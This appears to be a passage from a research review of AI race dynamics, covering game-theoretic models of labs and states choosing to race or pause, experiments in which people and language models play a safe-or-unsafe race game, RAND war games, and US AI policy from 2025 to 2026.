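The contest's share of the danger also depends on whether it is removed before or after the other pressure, labs' disregard for the harm they do to others. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it when labs already count all that harm closes only 39%. The two pressures multiply each other, so no single figure is correct, and the average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. Below about 12%, discounting and uncounted harm to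 others are enough to make labs race faster than Gan assumed, so none of the danger is left to attribute to the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although they asked a broader question than what would happen in an all-out race. The split is therefore most informative for people who already think the danger is very high.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concluded that the accord will not slow the race, since each lab gains as much as before from going faster. The audits might still make labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, it would also raise its research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common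 rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

A fall of 21 points would still be a major achievement, and the model probably understates the fall. In the model, labs can use 25% of their compute for safety and 75% for research, leaving none for customers, because serving customers earns them nothing. Real labs need that revenue, so they could not speed up as much. The model also does not cover how well the audits work.

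Restraint by one lab would help much less than a common rule. If one slowed to the common pace, the other two would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. Complete openness would do better, because if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. The finding that openness can be dangerous concerns a lab that learns only that its rival is close behind, which gives it a reason to hurry. That reason disappears if the lab also gets all of the rival's discoveries. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some findings private, so much of the benefit could be lost.

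### Does safety cost speed, and does the winner take all?

Most of these models assume that safety work slows a team down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by k units instead, the same reasoning gives the leader a safety level of d/(ke). With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the leader is completely safe when k is 0.4 or less. If safety work made a team faster, every team would choose as much of it as possible and racing would no longer lower safety. Better automatic testing might therefore do more than appeals for restraint, though the work of Stafford and colleagues suggests that making safety easier to achieve can also encourage earlier deployment.

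The assumption that the winner takes the whole prize has an even larger effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect this to leave them worse off, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect their decision. This result depends on the winner taking almost the whole prize. Sharing the prize weakens the rush to deploy, as does well-designed liability for the firm that causes harm. Gan's figures depend heavily on how much a head start matters. If it matters half as much, labs use only 8% of their compute for research and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

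The winner of an AI race might not take everything. Several companies now sell leading models to overlapping groups of customers, and a firm that releases a better one still has to keep its lead. Even in structural biology, where scientists greatly fear coming second, the losing paper receives 44% of the citations. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. The opposite view is that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself or disable rival projects, so a short lead would become permanent. Evidence from existing markets can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns systems more capable than any now on sale. But governments and companies that believe a short lead would become permanent will race whether or not they are right.

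In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms that gain from being first deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, because they want to learn from a rival's experience before taking the risk themselves.

### When safer systems sell better

The main alternative to all these models is that customers pay for safety. A bank or hospital can't use an AI agent that leaks data or ignores instructions, however capable it is. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, similarly argued that AI systems need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world.

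Suppose a company can release a model now and earn $10 million a month for a year, or spend the first two months testing it and sell it for the remaining ten. Testing is more profitable if customers will pay more than $12 million a month for the tested version, which is 20% more. Competition leads a company that expects this to test more, because reliability wins customers from its rivals.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become more valuable as AI makes other work cheap. If any firm can produce code or legal documents at almost no cost, the ability to show that the results are right and accept liability for errors remains scarce. They think verification will increasingly be the advantage that rivals find hardest to copy.

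But they also describe conditions in which companies skip verification. The cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while checking the result still takes an expert's time. Where checking is too expensive, a company can profit by deploying unverified systems, because it keeps the gains and others bear much of the risk. Companies may be tempted to use AI to check AI, but systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

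Customers therefore give companies a strong reason to prevent failures that customers would notice, but a much weaker one to prevent disasters that would harm everyone. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its own patients. It has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon, since it would receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

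## Mathematical models in which rivals slow down

In most of the models above, developers choose their speed only once, so none can respond to a rival. Real developers compete for years and can change speed whenever they like, so a firm that speeds up may provoke its rival to do the same. If a disaster would end everyone's profits, each firm also has a selfish reason to prefer that nobody races. Recent models show when these facts are enough to make rivals slow down.

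### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, which raises the threshold below which an AI system poses no danger. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster may happen at any time, and the danger can grow as the firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

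A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They can race forever, or they can "pace", which means moving at speed g along the threshold without any risk. Which of these is stable depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

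upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra profit growth a firm gets from its own added speed, before subtracting what it loses because of its rival's added speed. Between the two cutoffs, both firms do better if they both pace, but each does better to race if the other is racing.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table gives the value of each pattern relative to a firm's starting profit.

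| Hazard of racing | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Stable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. When one firm is at the threshold and its rival is slightly behind and keeps racing regardless, the leader gets 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.345 if it races from the start. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so perpetual racing is no longer stable.

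In the middle range, each firm can deter the other from racing by pacing until either one speeds up, and racing from then on. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Below the lower cutoff, the threat deters neither firm because both already prefer racing. If they also discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only possible outcome.

Progress on safety can have opposite effects in this model. If safety research moves faster, both cutoffs fall and pacing becomes easier to sustain. But if researchers make it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold, the hazard may drop below a cutoff and the firms may start to race. Stafford and colleagues similarly found that making a technology moderately safer can lead states to deploy it too soon.

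Restraint is also harder to start late. If the leading firm is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because existing systems would remain dangerous during a pause and the firm would give up too much growth while waiting for safety research. The firms in the model know where the threshold is, but real developers disagree about it. A firm with a higher estimate than its rivals could believe it was pacing while they thought it was racing. On the other hand, the model's firms care only about profit, and they would restrain themselves more readily if they also considered harm to others.

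### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Developers often use a model internally for some time before they release it. In a second version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can therefore race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices and responds.

If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, breaking the agreement by racing in secret is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.377 with a lag of a quarter of a time unit, 0.395 with half a unit and 0.410 with a full unit. Pacing is worth 0.400, so secret racing becomes the better choice when the lag exceeds about 0.61 units. That is a little over half the average time before a race at this hazard would end in disaster.

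An outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR could shorten or remove the lag if it had access to unreleased models. Firms might welcome this out of self-interest, because each could then trust the other to slow down. The calculation probably understates the value of such access, since only deployed systems are dangerous in this version of the model. In reality, internal systems can also cause harm, and outsiders would have little warning without such access.

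*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart once they stop. This assumption fits a company that would have to rebuild its teams and computing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology too far, but only by a limited amount. In one example, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a capability of about 1.9, while two competing firms could go on to about 3.5. At that point a firm would want to stop even if its rival were standing still, so each knows that the other will follow if it stops first.

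If a rival is slow to notice that a firm has stopped, the firm falls behind while the rival keeps adding to the danger, so both may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection ends the race, but it also tempts each firm to let the other stop first and follow only after confirming that it has. Making detection somewhat faster can therefore prevent an early stop that both firms would otherwise have made, while making it much faster leads both to stop early again.

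The firms also need to trust each other's judgement. Fudenberg and Koh allow for the possibility that a rival is the type that never stops:

- If a firm thinks this is likely, every outcome is a race to disaster.
- At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

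At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." In the model, that preference is enough only if his competitors believe him and can check. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, likewise concludes in his newsletter *Import AI 468* that companies could slow down only if they shared information about their progress and let others verify it, as in nuclear arms control.

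### Two states that race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when a state would pause the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically useful mental work, out of self-interest alone. Their two states choose once, so repeated contact plays no part. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a state that wins safely
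- 1 − W for a state whose rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1
- −C for both states if the winner loses control of its AI.

A state that pauses is slower but can still win. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a fairly small part, a state that races has an 82% chance of beating an equally capable rival that pauses. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

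Suppose that losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, so C is 3. A state that races against a pausing rival can expect:

0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3) ≈ 0.33

The other payoffs follow in the same way, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| A races | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

Each state does best by pausing if the other pauses and by racing if the other races. The states therefore no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't trust each other to pause.

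The cost of losing control determines which game they play. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85 here), and q the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. The number B measures how much racing helps. It equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where a larger σ means that the outcome of the race is more uncertain. A state should pause if its rival pauses when:

C ≥ qW(1 − e^(−B)) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

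It should pause even if its rival races when:

C ≥ qsW(e^B − 1) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

For the two equal states above, q is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, so the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below 1.6, and both pause above 8.9 without needing assurance. The thresholds change considerably with circumstances.

| Case | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
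|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, twice the uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| State that is ahead by 0.2 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| State that is behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The last two rows show that if one state is ahead by 0.2 and C is 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the weaker state races to exploit the pause. A country with a clear lead might accept a moratorium more readily than the country it is trying to restrain would.

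These thresholds are low partly because a pause costs so little in the model. If both states pause, one of them still wins superintelligence safely, and each has an even chance of being the one. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by contrast, a mutual pause means that nobody gets the prize. A pause is then stable only if the chance of disaster exceeds:

gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from disaster)

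This gives 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. With a 15% risk, the disaster must be at least 5.7 times as bad, compared with 1.6 times in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Whether states would agree to a pause therefore depends heavily on how long it would last and whether safe superintelligence would follow it. A commenter on the essay adds that a leader may value winning more than the country does, because superintelligence could extend the leader's own life.

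Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 international declaration on AI risks and the safety institutes that followed. But part of this trend has since reversed. They also cite President Biden's October 2023 order on safety testing, which his successor rescinded in January 2025. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. That is a reason to examine their reading of the trend carefully, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

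### When shared ruin deters nobody

The finance researcher David Tan reached a darker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first written in December 2025. Two players have to decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do it. If the first takes the whole prize, their payoffs are:

first to deploy = πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = −(1 − π)D

Here V is the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage each player suffers if it isn't, and I the cost of deployment. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever πV exceeds I.

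If V is 30, π is 0.8, D is 100 and I is 10 (all invented numbers), the first player to deploy has an expected payoff of 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the second has one of −20. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, even though it expects to lose. With these values of π, D and I, a player would rush whenever V is above 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the region's upper limit rises to 262.5 and its lower limit stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring either player.

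Each player's belief that it is more careful than its rival makes matters worse. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%, it would deploy even a worthless system, because it would lose 30 by going first but 40 by letting the rival go first. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow a race, and might speed it up, unless it led governments to change the payoffs. In the other two models, an accident that convinced everyone the danger was greater could lead to a pause.

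Tan's model differs from the other two because it assumes that one player's restraint does not lower the shared risk. If one player waits, its rival still deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike may avoid the war altogether. The model allows safety to improve with time, but it compares the two players at the same instant, so neither gains safety by waiting. If both could wait and get nothing, then with the numbers above, each would prefer 0 to −6 as long as it trusted the other to wait. The winner-takes-all prize also matters, but it doesn't explain the difference between the models, because Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is possible when the winner takes everything.

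Tan's assumption best fits the end of a race, when a rival has a system ready and nothing can stop its release. It fits less well while developers can still change speed in response to each other. This makes early agreements more promising than late ones, although an agreement that works for years could still fail in the last months of the race.

### What restraint needs in practice

Rivals have to agree roughly on how large the risk is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), concludes that coordination between countries has to rest on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side understands the risks, knows that the other does too, and knows that the other knows this. Suppose that one of the two equal states in the moratorium model puts C at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The first races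 because 1 is below the threshold of 1.6. The second would have paused, but it races because its rival does.

Rivals also need a way to verify each other's restraint, and models differ on when this is difficult. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the main problem is secret progress before deployment, which inspectors could reveal. Tan expects inspections to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, because a leader that knows it has time can be more careful. Near the end, however, the weaker side could learn from inspections that it is about to lose, and might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine verification with an agreement to share the prize. Some proposals would instead deter racing by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, but such threats invite escalation and could start a war between great powers, which Katzke and Futerman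 (2024) fear the race itself could cause.

The number of players also matters, although all three models have only two. If each rival has a 10% chance of being the type that never stops, a developer with five rivals has a 41% chance of facing at least one such rival. More participants also mean more laboratories to inspect. Fudenberg and Koh show that their limit on how far firms go can extend to larger groups, but only if everyone sees immediately when anyone stops.

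According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts that if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model of three labs, however, the other two slow down only modestly. A public commitment by one lab may therefore help, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement that covers its main rivals.

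## Experiments in which people and AI models play a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as the mathematical models predict. In their study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants played a similar race. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. The instructions described a race for technological supremacy and did not mention AI.

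### How a race adds up

In each round, a company moves forward one step if it chooses Safe and one and a half steps if it chooses Unsafe. Unsafe also earns more immediately. Each company gets 1 unit if both choose Safe and 2 units if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company gets 2.4 units and the Safe company gets 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied companies get 50 each.

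Unsafe choices carry a private risk. The winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race, with a probability of:

maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A company that finishes behind never suffers a setback, however often it chose Unsafe.

Suppose the maximum is 60% and the race ends after five rounds. The risk columns show the chance of a setback if the race stopped at that point and the player won or tied.

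| Round | A chooses | B chooses | Steps (A, B) | Pay so far (A, B) | A's risk | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1, 1.5 | 0.6, 2.4 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.0, 3.0 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4, 4 | 5.0, 5.0 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.5, 5 | 7.4, 5.6 | 45% | 30% |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 6.5, 6 | 8.4, 6.6 | 36% | 24% |

A wins by half a step. It has a 64% chance of keeping 108.4 units and a 36% chance of losing them all, so it can expect about 69 units. B keeps its 6.6 units for certain. If A had chosen Safe in round four, the companies would have tied and A could have expected only about 43 units. Choosing Unsafe therefore raised A's expected payoff by about 26 units, although it also raised the risk of losing everything from 24% to 36%.

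Over an average race, the maximum risk determines whether the two companies gain from restraint.

| Maximum risk | Each player's expected pay if both always choose Safe | If both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is above about 13%, both players do better if both choose Safe. But each still has an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins by half a step. Even if the maximum risk is 90%, that player's risk is only 10%, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

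### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, filing them publicly before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict Unsafe choices. To measure that attitude, they first asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

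Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The samples were large enough to rule out a big difference between the groups, but not a difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

This result fits the theory poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that if players readily copy strategies that earn more, an evolutionary model of the same game predicts that Unsafe play will fall from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at a maximum risk of 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the data best by assuming that players hardly respond to earnings. In that version, a player comparing two strategies has only a 52.5% chance of copying one that earns 10 units more, which is barely above chance. One possible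 reason for the theory's failure is that a single well-timed Unsafe step is a good bet in both groups.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Its participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than those in the other two groups. But 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as risk. When the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels are no longer significant.

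The stakes were also tiny. The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and participants received another £2 for about 20 minutes of their time. People may take risks with £2 that they would not take with a company, let alone a country.

### How players responded to their rival

After rejecting the main predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Such exploratory analysis is useful for finding ideas, but it is more likely to pick up chance patterns because researchers choose what to test after seeing the data.

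The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient in one of the main regressions is 0.64, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. People who were ahead seemed to choose Unsafe less often, but this depends on how the researchers set up the analysis.

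| Analysis | Odds of Unsafe after the opponent chose Unsafe | Odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor has one fixed effect | × 2.4 | × 1.1 (not significant) |
| Factors can change each other's effects | × 1.9 | × 0.79 (not significant) |
| The same, with the player's first choice added | × 1.8 | × 0.74 |
| Preregistered model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs | × 1.3 (not significant) | × 0.75 (not significant) |

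The evidence that players respond to their opponent's last move is fairly convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout, and the preregistered model attributes part of the apparent effect to this difference. It may attribute too much to it. The researchers matched players at random, so some pairs may have chosen Unsafe more often because the players were reacting to each other.

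Being behind has a much weaker effect than the study's title suggests. The effect is significant in only one of the four analyses, and only barely. In the last three rows, the figure for position also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being a step ahead was associated with somewhat higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. This is partly to be expected, because people who often choose Unsafe are more likely to be ahead.

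If players who are behind do take more risk, fear may not be the reason. In the example race, B had little chance of the prize unless it caught up, so it would have put only a few units at risk by trying. The rules also protect the loser from the winner's disaster, which would harm both players in a race with a shared hazard. With a 90% maximum, a player facing a rival that always chooses Unsafe can expect 16.6 units if it stays half a step behind, but only 6.8 if it draws level.

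The experiment had no group that played without a rival, which is its most important omission for the question of whether competition makes AI less safe. Every participant competed under the same rules, and only the maximum risk varied. The experiment therefore suggests how people respond to what a competitor does, but it can't show that having a competitor makes them take more risk. The players also had no regulator, customers or reputation to worry about, and they could not talk to each other or make an agreement.

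### When being behind makes people gamble

Earlier experiments on contests give more support to the idea that trailing competitors take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in these experiments often took more risks when they were unlikely to win, when risk improved their standing relative to others, or when the winner took more of the prize. But the results vary with the rules of the contest and who takes part.

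Suppose a player is 10 points behind with one round left, and only first place wins a prize. A safe move that gains nothing guarantees defeat. A gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 15 points gives the player a 20% chance of winning, and the 80% chance of a heavy loss doesn't matter because second place is worth nothing. If second place earned half the prize and a failed gamble forfeited it, the safe move would be better.

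How much risk competitors take also depends on how far behind they are. In 2012 the economists Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero published a study of professional weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt and so reveal how much risk they intend to take. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far down the ranking were more cautious. If AI developers behave similarly, a close follower that still has a realistic chance of winning would be most tempted to cut corners on safety.

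A leader does not always play safe either. In a 2010 paper on two-player contests, Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka showed that the leader's best choice depends on whether the players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If they do, the leader can protect its position by taking the same gamble as the follower. Two AI companies that skip the same safety test may be in this situation, because the outcome is likely to be the same for both.

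### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues, including both of the original researchers, replaced the people with language models. They tested seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three from Google's Gemini Flash family, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The study's full title calls them frontier models, but the OpenAI and Google ones are small, cheap versions. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

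Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models. The models also differed greatly in how they responded to the maximum risk. The figures below cover whole races, except that the figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
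|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 showed the clearest pattern, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Since its overall rate was 33%, it must also have chosen Unsafe only rarely at 60%. This is close to the policy that earns the most for two players who behave identically, because they earn slightly more by racing together at 10% and far more by being careful together at 60% and 90%. The model did not necessarily work this out, and because it played a copy of itself, it never faced a rival with a different policy.

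Pham and colleagues emphasise that people played in more varied ways than the models. A computer analysis sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, and people used all of them. GPT-5-nano kept to three mostly Safe patterns in 95% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 kept to two. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares 340 different people with 60 players that are all the same model with the same instructions. One person who played 60 times might be just as predictable. Together, the seven models played in a wide range of ways.

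Instructions had a large effect on the AI models. When the researchers added a description of how willing the company's executive was to take risks, the rate of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. But among people, the measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to play. If companies or governments used AI agents to make decisions in a real race, a few words about how bold to be could therefore matter more than the actual level of risk.

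The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two small OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players increased.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

The number of players also changes the payoff for each round and the length of the instructions, so these rates don't isolate the effect of competition. GPT-5-nano showed some sign of taking more risk when it was behind. Without a description of the executive, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than players in last place (50%), probably again because players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front.

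It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed its rate of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. Such mistakes would make its choices almost meaningless as a guide to strategy. The larger Claude models may well keep track of a race much better, but the study did not give them the same test.

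### War games with officials

Some exercises put more experienced people in a more realistic situation. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI initiative runs two-hour games in which participants play a committee that advises the US president during an AI crisis. Girven, writing for the initiative, describes 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, and they played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about 13 people in each game. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

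*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario most relevant to racing, which also has the clearest published design. Participants first learn from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the participants recommend what the president should do.

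Rivalry pushed participants in different directions. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who gave more weight to the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits the mathematical models, in which a player's choice to race depends on the size of the winner's advantage and the harm a disaster would do.

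Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check claims about AGI for itself. The Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement in the scenario might both have been wrong, so a committee that believed them too readily could have joined a race that was less close than it looked.

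In *Intelligence Rising*, another exercise, teams play rival countries and AI companies, so a move by one can provoke a real response from another. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, had become more likely. The moderator, rather than the players, raised the risk of war, so the escalation partly reflects what the organisers expected to happen.

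Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw lessons from games held between September 2020 and July 2024. They rely on structured interviews with the exercise's lead facilitators, conducted by an independent interviewer. Facilitators who have watched many games can notice patterns that would not be visible in a single session. But they also know what the exercise is meant to teach, and their recollections cannot replace a count of how often teams raced, cooperated or cut back on safety.

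RAND says the purpose of its games is preparation, not prediction. As evidence about racing, the games have the same main weakness as the experiment with pairs, since every group faced a rival. Some participants might have called for faster American development even without a Chinese programme, because an American company had just claimed a historic breakthrough. RAND could test this by giving half of the groups, chosen at random, the same American announcement with no news from China.

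## How governments and AI companies have treated safety under competition

Researchers can't run an experiment to test whether rivalry has made real decisions less safe, so they have to look for evidence in the record. One kind of evidence is the reason people give for weakening a safeguard, but they may blame a rival because it sounds better than wanting to save money. Another is timing. Rivalry is a more likely cause if a company drops a safeguard days after a competitor's breakthrough than if it does so after an election. A comparison with a similar organisation under less pressure would be the most useful evidence, but every leading AI developer has rivals.

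### American dominance and the White House accord

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Three days later he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), opens with Trump's statement that competitors are racing to exploit new technologies, so the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In December he again cited a race with adversaries when he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

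The timing of the repeal fits the stated reason poorly. Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's safety order, which they described as an obstacle to innovation and a vehicle for left-wing ideas. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American politicians, came out on the day of the repeal, too late to have caused it. Biden had also faced a Chinese rival when he issued the order in 2023, and the main change since then was the party in power. Rivalry with China gave the new administration a good argument against regulation, but the administration might well have repealed the order anyway.

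The administration still pursued safety in the narrow sense of preventing large-scale harm. In its Action Plan, it told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

In September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement with AI companies. It has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Companies are to have strong internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to stop their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) adds that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that the president called it "morally binding".

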